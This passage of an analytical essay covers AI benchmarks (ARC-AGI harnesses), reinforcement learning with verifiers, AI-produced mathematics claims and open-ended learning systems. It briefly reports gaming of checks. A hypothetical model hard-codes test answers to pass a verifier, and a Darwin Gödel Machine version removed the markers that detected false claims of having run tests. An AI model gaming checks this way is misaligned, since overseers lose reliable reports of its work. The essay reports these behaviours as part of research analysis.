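The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet and Knoop also founded, runs competitions on the puzzles and tests commercial models. The foundation has had to replace its test twice. Its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that people need about 30 seconds for a typical puzzle in the first set and about 300 seconds for one in the second, ARC-AGI-2. The second set's designers also tried to exclude puzzles that blind program search could solve (*ARC-AGI-2*, 2025).

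| Test | Date | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2020 | Competition winner, using program search | about 20% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2024 | Best competition score, using test-time training | 53.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | May 2025 | o3 | 3.0% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 2025 | Competition winner | 24% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.5% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
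| ARC-AGI-3, Standard harness | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |
| ARC-AGI-3, Provider Adapter harness | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% |

Test-time training adjusts a network's weights using the examples in the puzzle being solved. According to the paper, LLMs later improved because they reasoned before answering. In March 2026, models that only predict text still did badly on the first set, regardless of their size. This supports the researchers who said scaling pre-training alone wouldn't be enough.

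ARC-AGI-3 replaced the puzzles with small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has up to five keys, an undo command and a click. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. The system prompt tells a model little more than that it is playing a game and its goal is to win.

One game, tu93, is a maze with guards and moving patrols. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how Astra played it in a separate test where it could write and run programs. Astra first wrote a program to find routes through the maze, then others to model the combat rules and patrol movements, and one to compare its predictions with what happened on the screen. ARC Prize (2026) gave its first ARC-AGI-3 milestone prize to a much smaller LLM that also plays by writing and running programs. This looks a lot like program synthesis, except that the LLM writes the programs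 itself instead of searching through a fixed library. Chollet can fairly count this as evidence for his view, although the LLM learned to write programs through training.

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 are easy to misread because they depend on speed. If a typical successful human needs h actions to finish a level and the model needs a, the model's score for that level is

(h / a)²

up to a cap. A model that needs twice as many actions as the human therefore gets 25%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth only a fifteenth of the total, so a model that finished the first level of every game at human speed and then got stuck would score 6.7%. The best model in March 2026 was well below that.

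The foundation's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games also needs careful reading. Ten people tried each game, and a game could enter the test if at least two of them finished it. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would score about 48% on the public games.

### What the harness contributed

Astra's two scores come from the same model in two harnesses. A harness is the software that supplies a model's tools, memory and instructions. In the Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it writes for itself. In the Provider Adapter harness, it also keeps its private reasoning from one move to the next, and the software condenses the record when it gets too long.

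OpenAI complained about the benchmark's official harness in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026). The harness threw away the model's reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest part of the record once it passed 175,000 characters. GPT-5.6 Sol had access to its earlier moves and brief notes, but not the plans behind them. Changing both settings raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but its objection is sound, because human testers could remember their plans from one move to the next.

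TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticizes coverage of Astra's result. Many articles, including one of TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, though the two models had used different harnesses. TNW also notes that Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter with its reasoning effort set to "none", but 62.7% in the Standard harness even at maximum effort.

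However, the headline is overstated. In the Standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra 62.7%. With retained reasoning and condensed records, Sol scored 38.3% on the public games, which are easier, and Astra scored 99.9% on secret ones. Astra scored far higher in both comparisons, so the harness can't explain most of its improvement over Sol.

A harness can also help in a less acceptable way, by containing a human's strategy. A team at Duke University built such a harness while working with three of the public games. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of a fourth game, but the score stayed at 0.0% on a fifth. The harness helped only where the designers' ideas suited the game. The Provider Adapter, by contrast, supplies memory, which is useful in any long task, and OpenAI uses the same features in its ordinary products.

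Astra's run in the Provider Adapter got a better result than its run in the Standard harness and cost less, at $18,817 compared with $26,098. Across the 55 games, that is roughly $340 and $475 a game. The foundation paid its human testers about $13 for each game they tried, plus $5 for each one they finished.

### Adaptation or practice?

There is good reason to suspect that models have practiced for the first two ARC tests. *ARC-AGI-3* explains how a company could set up such practice. A model invents new puzzles in the same style, solves them, and trains on the reasoning behind the solutions that a program confirms as correct. After millions of rounds, a secret puzzle may closely resemble one the model has already seen, even if nobody leaked it.

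The foundation's prompt for Gemini 3 Deep Think used numbers for colours, as ARC's data files do, without saying what the numbers meant. The foundation also found that the model's reasoning nevertheless correctly identified "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)". This shows that the model had seen ARC material, but not how much the material raised its score. The rise on ARC-AGI-2 from 3.0% to 92.5% in 14 months is therefore a poor measure of models' progress on unfamiliar problems.

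ARC-AGI-3 is better protected. The public can see 25 games, and the foundation deliberately made the secret ones different and harder. One of its checks for novelty compared the programs needed to solve two games. The games were probably too similar if a single program could solve both and was at most half as long as two separate programs combined. OpenAI may well have trained Astra on other games, and outsiders can't inspect what it used, but Astra would still have had to learn by playing what the keys do in a game it had never seen. The main remaining risk is that some secret games could leak, as the paper acknowledges, because they pass through the companies' own servers whenever the foundation tests a model.

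In the Provider Adapter, Astra also used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The foundation had expected models to keep needing many more actions than people even after they learned to win, and now says it was wrong.

By Chollet's definition, though, this doesn't make Astra more intelligent than the testers. His definition takes earlier experience into account, but the score counts only actions inside the game. Astra may have practised on more games than a person could play in a lifetime. The resulting skill would still be useful, but the score would be weak evidence of how quickly Astra acquired it.

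Both readings are partly right, but the evidence from ARC-AGI-3 favours real adaptation. Earlier critics said that people must state the problem before a trained system can start. In ARC-AGI-3, people stated hardly any of the problem, and Astra worked out the rules and the goal. Saba's claim that networks always fail outside their training distribution can be true only if games with new rules count as part of that distribution, in which case it rules out very little.

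The games are still closed environments. Their designers fixed the rules and the winning condition, even though the player didn't know them, and the same action in the same situation always has the same result. ARC Prize says the test doesn't represent the complexity and open-endedness of the real world, and it doesn't claim that Astra is AGI. The designers made the games so that ordinary people could finish them, and didn't search for situations that would defeat Astra in particular. Such a search can expose weaknesses in a system that looks unbeatable, as it did when somebody trained an opponent to look for weaknesses in KataGo.

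## Does reinforcement learning teach more than the tasks people can grade?

AlphaGo Zero could practise Go without anyone marking its games. Engineers now train LLMs in much the same way on mathematics and programming, using a verifier, a procedure that automatically checks whether an answer is correct. Critics can point out that somebody has to build a verifier for each kind of task, so the models are still training in a closed environment. This objection matters less if the models learn something they can use on other tasks, rather than only how to pass those checks.

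### How a model learns from a verifier

Engineers start with an existing LLM, the base model, and repeat three steps.

1. Sample. The model writes several answers to one question, often eight. The answers differ because the software picks each token partly at random.
2. Check. In mathematics, a program compares the final answer with the known one. In programming, it runs the model's code on a set of tests. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0.
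3. Strengthen. The training procedure adjusts the weights so that answers which did better than the group's average become more likely, and the others less likely.

A popular version called GRPO gives each answer a score, its advantage:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose two of the eight answers are right. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that if all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the question. A model with a 5% chance of answering correctly gets all eight wrong about two thirds of the time, so it learns least from the hardest questions.

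Reinforcement learning suits mathematics and programming because a computer can check millions of answers quickly. Most work can't be checked that quickly. A school, for example, may need years to find out whether its new timetable helped.

### When the base model wins

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, asked whether this training lets a model solve new problems or only makes it more reliable on problems it could already solve. They used a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

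pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

In a hypothetical comparison, Model A has a 2% chance of solving each problem, while Model B has a 60% chance on each of half the problems and no chance on the rest.

| Attempts per problem | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 30% |
| 8 | 15% | 50% |
| 35 | 51% | 50% |
| 256 | 99% | 50% |

Anyone who wants a single answer should use Model B, but Model A can eventually solve nearly everything.

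Yue and colleagues compared base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with their reinforcement-trained versions on mathematics, programming and questions about pictures. The trained versions did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, the largest base model was about nine points ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts.

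With that many attempts, a model might get the right number by luck. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind the answers to some of the hardest problems. On one test, the base model had solved 25 of these, and for 24 of them at least one attempt contained correct reasoning. They concluded that this kind of training doesn't produce new ways of reasoning. Distillation, in which a model trains on solutions written by a stronger model, did raise the score, however many attempts the model was allowed.

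The conclusion depends on what it means for a model to be able to solve a problem. An LLM gives every possible text some probability, however tiny, so with unlimited attempts it would produce any proof. Yue and colleagues answer that their base models needed only a realistic number of attempts. Even so, if training raised the chance of a correct answer from one in a million to one in two, most people would say the model had learned to solve the problem. Extra attempts also help only when someone can recognise the right answer, as a programmer can by running good tests on 256 attempts and keeping the one that works. A patient given 256 diagnoses would not know which was right.

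### Longer training and harder problems

ProRL (2025), a paper from NVIDIA, replied that the pattern appears only in fields where the base model was already well trained. It reported that in other fields, reinforcement learning could substantially extend the reasoning of a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained for much longer than usual.

Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), a team that included NVIDIA researchers, then compared the ProRL models with their base model on 3,404 questions, allowing up to thousands of attempts at each. *The Invisible Leash?* reports that the second ProRL model solved 48 questions the base model never solved, but failed on 175 that the base model had solved. Thirty-nine of the 48 were outside mathematics, which partly supports ProRL's developers. ProRL kept its lead on three tasks however many attempts the team allowed, but more often the base model caught up. In a puzzle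 that involves colouring the points of a network so that no two linked points match, ProRL succeeded 96% of the time with one attempt and the base model 12%, but both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, think such losses hide real gains. If one of eight attempts at a problem succeeds, the model's chance of solving it on each attempt is probably around 1/8, and its pass@256 is already 1 − (7/8)²⁵⁶, or almost 100%. More practice on that problem can hardly raise pass@256, but it still makes the model's answers more alike, which can make it lose rare solutions to other problems. Between the fifth and twentieth passes through the training questions, one model's pass@1 rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while its pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

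During this training, the model became able to solve some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number of others. When Chen and colleagues trained only on problems the model had not yet solved, its pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, rose above the base model's on difficult tests. Their verifier scores a wrong answer −1 instead of 0, so even eight failures can steer the model away from what it tried.

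Cai and colleagues used a teacher instead. In each of three rounds, they found problems near the limit of what the model could solve in 256 attempts, showed the model the teacher's worked solutions to about 20 of them, and then resumed reinforcement learning. Average pass@256 rose 9.8 points above the base models', while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. But the new ideas came from the teacher, so the result fits what Yue and colleagues found about distillation.

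Other experiments suggest that models can combine old skills in new ways. In Countdown, the solver must reach a target number by combining given numbers, for example 3 × 7 + 5 = 26. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, found that training helped with longer lists of numbers and with solution forms that weren't in the training problems. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of math problems so that the second needed the answer to the first. Training on pairs instead of single problems raised a small model's score on chains of three problems from 40% to 69%. According to *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025), a model learns such combinations only if it already has the separate skills.

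In *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, Liu (2026) claims to have proved that RLVR must make an LLM worse at some problems. In Liu's model, an LLM has a fixed set of strategies, and training only changes how often it uses each. Suppose 70% of problems can be solved only with algebra and the other 30% only by drawing a diagram. An LLM that picks each strategy half the time scores 50%. If training makes it pick algebra 90% of the time, its score rises to 0.9 × 70% + 0.1 × 30% = 66%, but its chance of solving a diagram problem falls from 50% to 10%.

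The proof depends heavily on two assumptions. The first is that each strategy is the only one, or nearly the only one, that works on some problems. Liu shows that if one strategy is instead at least as good as the others on every problem, training can improve some results without making any worse. The second is that the list of strategies never grows and no strategy gets better with practice, so the theorem can't show whether training creates new strategies.

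Together, the experiments show that reinforcement learning mostly makes existing solutions more reliable and sometimes produces new ones. Most of the experiments used small models, so they are weak evidence about the largest models.

### From graded tasks to ungraded ones

Narrow training could still be valuable if it helped with tasks that no program can mark. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a four-billion-parameter model on 5,000 prompts each. They trained one copy on mathematics with a verifier, and another on open-ended conversation with a reward model, a network trained on people's preferences to score answers. They also tested General-Reasoner, a model of the same size that its developers had trained on 230,000 questions with checkable answers from many subjects.

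| Training | Mathematics (MATH500) | Programming (HumanEval) | Conversation (AlpacaEval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 |
| Mathematics with a verifier | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 |
| General-Reasoner | 77.0 | 85.4 | 30.3 |
| Conversation with a reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 |

Training on mathematics made the model much better at programming and also improved its conversation. But conversation improved about twice as much when the model trained on it directly, and General-Reasoner's question set, though 46 times larger, made almost no difference to conversation. An LLM judged the conversations, so those scores partly reflect that LLM's preferences.

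Training on conversation improved performance in mathematics almost as much as training on mathematics did, so some of the gain may come from reinforcement learning in general rather than from the subject. Wu and colleagues cite a finding that models can improve even when rewards are noisy or spurious.

There is also evidence from a much larger model, Kimi K2.7 Code, an open model with a trillion parameters. Surge AI, a company that makes training tasks, trained it on 1,700 programming tasks. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, report gains of 4.7 to 20 points on six outside benchmarks. The largest gain was on a test of building complete software systems, which can take hours and is unlike anything in the training tasks. However, this test has only 20 tasks, of which the model solved one before the training and five after it.

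Mehta and colleagues think the model mainly learned to finish its work. On one benchmark, the base model's typical failed attempt already passed 86% of the tests for the new feature. After training, the model more often covered every requirement and based its tests on the request rather than on its own code. Such habits could help outside programming. The same group had earlier trained a model on office work with no programming tasks, and the model's score on a programming benchmark rose from 20.5% to 26.3%. Surge AI has a commercial interest in these results.

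One way to broaden what AI can do is to keep building graded training environments until they cover most kinds of work. If training in one environment didn't help in others, people would have to build one for every job. Mehta and colleagues' results suggest that training on a fairly small number of good tasks can improve performance on many related ones. Experts still had to write every task and its hidden checks, and the conversation scores suggest that adding checkable questions improves performance much less on work that has no checkable answer.

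### Passing the check without doing the task

A verifier rewards any answer that passes, including answers that don't solve the actual problem. Suppose a model has to write a program that adjusts a recipe for any number of guests, and the tests cover only four, six and ten. A program that just stores the answers for those three numbers passes every test but is useless for seven guests. If one of the model's eight attempts takes this shortcut and the others fail, training makes the shortcut more likely.

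Mehta and colleagues hid the tests of the requested feature from the model, so it couldn't write code to match them. They also used a reward that discouraged it from breaking one feature to add another:

reward = (1 if every test of the existing features passes, otherwise 0) × share of the new checks passed

A model that passes three of 12 new checks earns a reward of 0.25. One that passes all 12 but breaks an existing feature that the tests cover earns zero. Neither the partial credit nor the penalty helps with a requirement that no test covers.

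Ding and Wang (2026), in *Grounded Scaling*, calculate how far an imperfect verifier can mislead:

true average reward ≥ measured average reward − C√(2ε)

C is the largest possible size of a reward, and ε measures how far the verifier's outcomes differ from the real ones. If C is 1 and ε is 0.02, the gap between the measured and real average reward can be as large as 0.2, so a model with a measured average of 0.9 might have a real average of 0.7. Further training then can't be relied on to bring real improvement. In practice the gap may also grow, because training favours answers that the verifier wrongly accepts. An ε measured on ordinary answers could be much too small for the answers a model gives after a million rounds of training.

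### Can a model discover new mathematics?

Mathematics is a closed environment, because its rules are fixed and a program called Lean can check every step of a proof translated into its language. But a proof can establish something nobody knew, which makes mathematics a hard case for the view that trained systems only do what people have already worked out.

Mathematics benchmarks have become too easy for the best models. QbitAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of very difficult problems, and had then solved the only problem in that tier that no AI had yet solved. When the tier launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5%, though Epoch has since corrected the problems. But benchmark writers know the answers to their questions, so problems that no one has solved are a better test of discovery.

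A correct solution to an "unsolved" problem may not be new either. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager wrote that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that Thomas Bloom, who runs a website of these problems, corrected him. "Open" on the site meant only that Bloom didn't know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found existing papers he had missed.

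OpenAI made a much bigger claim in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), that an internal system had proved a smooth fluid flow can break down, with speeds that grow without limit. Mathematicians had wanted to know for about 90 years whether the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, allow this. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*, about 10,000 agents worked on the problem for 88 hours, and another model took 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean. When that report came out in September, nobody had independently verified the proof, and the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a $1 million prize for a solution, hadn't accepted it.

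On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it thought significant. The average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. One of the claimed results is a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a major open problem in theoretical computer science.

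OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised 14 others. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI said it had found the problems in an internal audit and had released about half the results without full verification. According to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026), about 42% of the main results have a Lean version. Lean can confirm that a proof is valid, but people still have to check that the formal statement matches the original question and that the result is new.

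Independent checking had barely begun in October. An advisory group of mathematicians said the release included solutions to hundreds of open questions, but the group hadn't endorsed the findings. OpenAI says nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent, but it kept the prompts private. The MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland told Scientific American that such claims should count as unverified until others can use the model and repeat the results. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* quotes him.

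If even a small share of these results are correct and new, a trained system can make discoveries inside a closed environment. The results don't show how much reinforcement learning contributed, because OpenAI hasn't published a comparison with the base model. They also don't show that the system would do as well where no program can check its work.

### How much of the work do people do?

A critic can also point out that people supplied the questions. OpenAI picked the 4,000 problems, and it says it began work on Navier–Stokes after hearing rumours that two researchers had solved a related problem. Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, calls this kind of dependence "anthropogenic debt". He lists one thing that the machine contributes to an LLM's success, adjusting the parameters, and 17 that people contribute, including the training data,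 the network design, the choice of problems and the prompt.

Roitblat argues that people do the hard part, defining the problem, before the computation starts. Much of the difficulty in protecting Venice from the sea, for example, is deciding which problem to solve. Engineers could raise the city, build barriers across the lagoon or try to slow climate change. Nobody has a list of permitted moves or a test that shows when the problem is solved.

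Roitblat also thinks that today's models can't solve new problems that need insight. One example is the problem of covering a draughtboard with 31 dominoes when two opposite corners are missing, leaving 62 squares. A computer could work through millions of arrangements, but someone with the right idea sees at once that it is impossible, because each domino covers one black and one red square, and the missing corners are the same colour. Roitblat accepts that an LLM can repeat this solution from the web, but says it couldn't find such an idea for an unsolved problem.

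One reply is that the two lists don't measure how much each side contributes, since "adjusting the parameters" covers everything the network learns. Similar lists for education would say that a school supplies the teachers, books, timetable and exams, while the pupil only adjusts some connections in her brain, even though those adjustments include everything she learns.

The mathematics results may also refute his prediction about insight, if mathematicians confirm them. Roitblat could answer that a correct solution doesn't show how the system found it, so the model might have worked through a huge number of routine steps. That is a fair warning about any one result, but if no solution could count as evidence of insight, his claim would be impossible to test. His point about choosing problems is stronger. Astra worked out the goals of unfamiliar games for itself, but finding a goal that a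 designer has hidden is easier than deciding what to do about Venice.

### Grounded scaling

Ding and Wang, who work at Alibaba, want to get more of the feedback from the world instead of from people who write tests. In what they call grounded scaling, AI agents learn and work in real commerce, where a payment clears or doesn't and a parcel arrives or doesn't. They set five conditions for a suitable environment:

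- It pays for itself.
- An independent source can confirm the outcomes.
- It allows both fast digital actions and fairly quick physical ones.
- It is large and varied.
- It gives software stable, prompt and accurately ranked responses.

The last condition matters because errors build up, as they do in the Tower of Hanoi. Suppose an agent has to find suppliers, compare them, ask about changes, negotiate, pay and check the delivery. If the environment responds correctly at each step with probability δ, the agent completes k steps with probability δ^k. For these six steps, that probability is 53% when δ is 0.9 and 26% when δ is 0.8.

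Agents can succeed more often by retrying failed steps. If each step has a 90% chance of success, two independent tries raise it to 99%, and all six steps succeed 94% of the time. Ding and Wang accept this arithmetic but argue that time and cost limit the number of retries. A retry also helps only if the agent notices the failure and can undo it, which is easier after a failed search than after paying the wrong supplier.

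Supporters of simulation can say that it has already worked for Go, robot hands and walking robots, without a real marketplace. Ding and Wang answer that a simulator can produce only situations that its designers allowed for, while real buyers and sellers keep producing others. They haven't yet shown that agents learn more from commerce, and they propose experiments to find out. They also admit that their best evidence comes from business purchasing, which is a large part of Alibaba's business.

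Grounded scaling would give models practice with unscripted events, which a fixed set of questions can't. But it works by closing part of the domain. It replaces websites made for people with interfaces made for software, and it relies on outcomes that a computer can confirm. For example, a computer can use a delivery record to confirm that a wedding dress arrived on time and in the right size, but not that the bride likes it.

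## Can a system keep finding and learning new tasks without a limit set in advance?

Ding and Wang want to train agents in real commerce, where the agents would meet unscripted events but people would still decide what they should buy and sell. Some researchers want AI systems that also find their own problems and don't run out of them. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024), a Google DeepMind paper, formally defines such an open-ended system.

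### A definition of open-endedness

A system produces a series of things, such as designs, proofs or strategies for a game. An observer looks at them in order and tries to predict the ones still to come. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's error in predicting product number T after seeing the first t products, and let E stand for the average. The system is novel if

for every t and every T > t, there is a T′ > T with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]

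In words, whichever future product the observer considers, a less predictable one comes later. The system is learnable if

for every t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]

which means that seeing more products always makes a given later one easier to predict. An open-ended system is both novel and learnable.

Suppose a man is teaching himself to cook and has the same friend round for dinner every week. After five dinners, she can roughly guess the sixth but has no idea what the fiftieth will be. After forty-nine, she can guess the fiftieth fairly well because she has seen how he got from omelettes to soufflés, but she still can't guess the hundredth. His cooking is open-ended to her as long as the dinners she has seen help her predict the next one and those much further ahead remain unpredictable.

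A random-number generator isn't open-ended. Once an observer has learned that a die shows each number a sixth of the time, her loss is −ln(1/6), or 1.79, on every later roll, so the rolls never get harder to predict. Hughes and colleagues make the same point about a television showing static. If someone keeps switching the television to a new channel at random, what it shows stays novel, but it isn't learnable, because the earlier channels don't help the viewer predict the next one.

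AlphaGo meets the definition of open-endedness, according to Hughes and colleagues. They treat each new version of its strategy during training as something the system produced. Its winning moves surprised professionals, who played better against it after studying them, yet later versions could still beat people who had learned from earlier ones. Go has a finite number of positions, so this can't continue forever, but the definition allows a system to be open-ended for a limited period. A system can therefore meet the definition inside a closed environment, though AlphaGo's discoveries were all about Go.

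An LLM with fixed weights is not open-ended to an observer who can model its training data. Once the observer has learned the fixed distribution of that data, nothing the LLM produces is new in the required sense. Few people could learn it, and Hughes and colleagues accept that an LLM may look open-ended to a human, who would forget the early articles long before finishing reading Wikipedia. They also accept that the argument weakens when developers retrain a model on new data, or when the model builds on earlier results in its prompt and something outside the model checks them.

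Hughes and colleagues still expect training on passive data, meaning text or video collected beforehand, to be insufficient. To keep surprising an observer in ways she can learn from, a system has to take account of what it has already produced and what she now expects. A fixed data set could teach this only if it showed how discoveries happen, and people seldom write that down. A published proof, for example, usually leaves out the ideas that didn't work. Hughes and colleagues claim that collecting such a data set in advance would be very inefficient, not that it would be impossible. They would rather have a system make guesses, test them and learn from the results, as scientists do.

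### Systems that generate tasks or programs

One way to produce learnable novelty is for one program to invent tasks while another learns to do them. The first program must choose tasks of a suitable difficulty, and a common measure for this is regret:

regret = best possible score − the learner's score

Regret is the gap between the best possible score on a task and the learner's score. If the best possible score in a maze is 90, a learner that scores 88 has a regret of 2 and little left to learn there, while one that scores 30 has a regret of 60 and should practise. If the maze has no exit, the best possible score is 0, so the regret is also 0 and a program that looks for high regret won't choose it. In practice, the program has to estimate the best possible score. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) describes MAESTRO, which used regret to choose levels and opponents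 together in laser tag and car racing. During training, the laser-tag levels filled up with walls and the racetracks gained more sharp bends.

POET, which a team at Uber published in 2019, generates obstacle courses for simulated two-legged walkers. It makes small random changes to existing courses, such as a wider gap or a taller stump, and keeps the new ones that are neither too easy nor too hard for the current walkers. Each course has its own walker, but POET sometimes tries a walker from another course and makes the replacement if it does better. In one run, a walker on flat ground had learned to shuffle along on one knee. POET moved a copy to a course with stumps, where it had to learn to stand up, and the copy later replaced the original on flat ground. Hughes and colleagues report that POET's walkers eventually crossed courses that walkers couldn't learn to cross through direct training.

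DeepMind's XLand generates three-dimensional worlds and games, such as finding an object or hiding from another player. The second version has 25 billion possible tasks. In 2023, DeepMind trained an agent called AdA there, which practised on the tasks from which it could currently learn most. AdA gradually became able to do more of the tasks held back from training, some at the first attempt and others after a few tries. According to Hughes and colleagues, its new abilities began to level off after about a month of training.

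Voyager (2023) plays Minecraft, a game in which players dig up materials and make tools from them. It uses GPT-4 without changing its weights. GPT-4 is told what the character is carrying, proposes a next task and writes a program to carry it out. If the program fails, Voyager adds the error message to the prompt and has GPT-4 write another version. If the program works, Voyager saves it in a library so that later programs can use it. Its developers report that it obtained 3.3 times as many different items as earlier LLM agents.

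AlphaEvolve, which DeepMind announced in May 2025, invents programs but not tasks. People give it a program to improve and another program that scores the results. LLMs propose changes, the second program scores each new version, and the good ones go into an archive that supplies material for the next round. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications, while Volker Strassen's method from 1969 needs 49. DeepMind says a scheduling rule AlphaEvolve found recovers about 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing capacity.

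The Darwin Gödel Machine (2025), by Jenny Zhang and colleagues, is a programming agent that rewrites the code of its own harness. Each new version takes a programming test. Working versions stay in an archive even if they score badly, since their descendants may do well. Over 80 rounds, the score on a set of SWE-bench problems rose from 20% to 50%. The agent's changes included better tools for editing files and making several attempts, then choosing the best. In another experiment, the team wanted it to stop claiming to have run tests when it hadn't. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers that the checking software used to detect false claims.

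| System | What it generates | What people fixed |
|---|---|---|
| POET | Obstacle courses and walkers | The simulator, the walker's body, the types of obstacle and the score |
| XLand and AdA | Worlds, games and an agent that plays them | The simulator and the parts from which it builds every task |
| Voyager | Tasks and programs | The game, the basic commands and the overall aim of discovering many different things |
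| AlphaEvolve | Programs | The problem and the scoring program |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | New versions of its own code | The LLM, the test problems and the rule for choosing which version to change |

The tasks available in POET and XLand limit how long their agents can keep learning. POET's walkers have nothing left to learn once they can cross every course it can generate. Hughes and colleagues think that AdA, which was trained in XLand, would need a richer environment and a more capable agent to keep learning for much longer.

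AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine don't have this problem, because an LLM can write an unlimited number of programs. The score limits them instead. Once a version of the Darwin Gödel Machine solves every test problem, the test can't identify a better one. Voyager avoids a fixed score by asking GPT-4 what to try next and whether it has worked, so its progress depends on GPT-4's judgment. That is a looser limit than a list of obstacles, but the game still has a finite number of things to make.

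### The "era of experience"

David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo, wants agents to learn from the world, which has no list of obstacles. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) divide recent AI history into periods. In the first, reinforcement learning agents mastered many games and simulations but didn't progress from closed problems with one exact reward to open-ended problems. LLMs then became competent at a huge range of tasks by learning from human text, but they lacked AlphaZero's ability to discover things for itself. Silver and Sutton expect the next generation of agents to combine that ability with the breadth of LLMs.

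The agent Silver and Sutton propose would have one continuous stream of experience lasting months or years, instead of a series of separate conversations. It would use instruments and software as well as chat, and it would plan using its own predictions of what its actions will do. Its rewards would come from results, such as what someone who ate a cake thought of it, rather than from an expert's rating of the recipe. An agent that learns from the expert's ratings can't discover a good cake that the expert would have dismissed.

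People would still set the goals. If a user asks for help learning Spanish, a network might choose her exam results as the reward, then adjust that choice according to how satisfied she is. But an exam covers only a closed set of tasks, so an agent could drill her on past papers until she got top marks but still couldn't order lunch in Madrid. Silver and Sutton expect users' complaints to lead to a bad reward being corrected over time, though they admit there is no guarantee.

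Exam results also arrive too rarely to guide each lesson. Sutton's answer to delays of this kind is temporal difference learning, which reacts to changes in the agent's own forecast:

error = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here r is the latest reward, and V(s) and V(s′) are the agent's estimates of future rewards before and after its latest action. Suppose the agent estimates the student's chance of passing at 0.5 before a week of listening practice and 0.6 afterwards. She hasn't taken the exam, so r is 0, and with γ at 1 the error is 0.1. This makes the agent more likely to suggest listening practice, even before she takes the exam. The method works only if the agent's forecasts are roughly right, and the agent improves them by comparing them with real results. A student takes only a few exams, while a backgammon program can play a million games, so the agent would probably have to learn from many students.

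Silver and Sutton's leading example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, generated 100 million more, and reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. A verifier checked every step. Most of their other examples are games, so the examples are stronger evidence that AI can learn from experience than that it can learn from a world without fixed rules.

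### Sutton's case against LLMs

Sutton is harsher about LLMs when he speaks for himself. In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview, Patel asked him what they lack. He replied that they learn what a person would say in a given situation, not what will happen if somebody says it. For example, an LLM learns to write a letter asking a landlord to mend a boiler from other people's letters, but it gets no feedback on whether this one works. If the landlord raises the rent instead, the model's weights stay the same and it will write the next tenant a similar letter.

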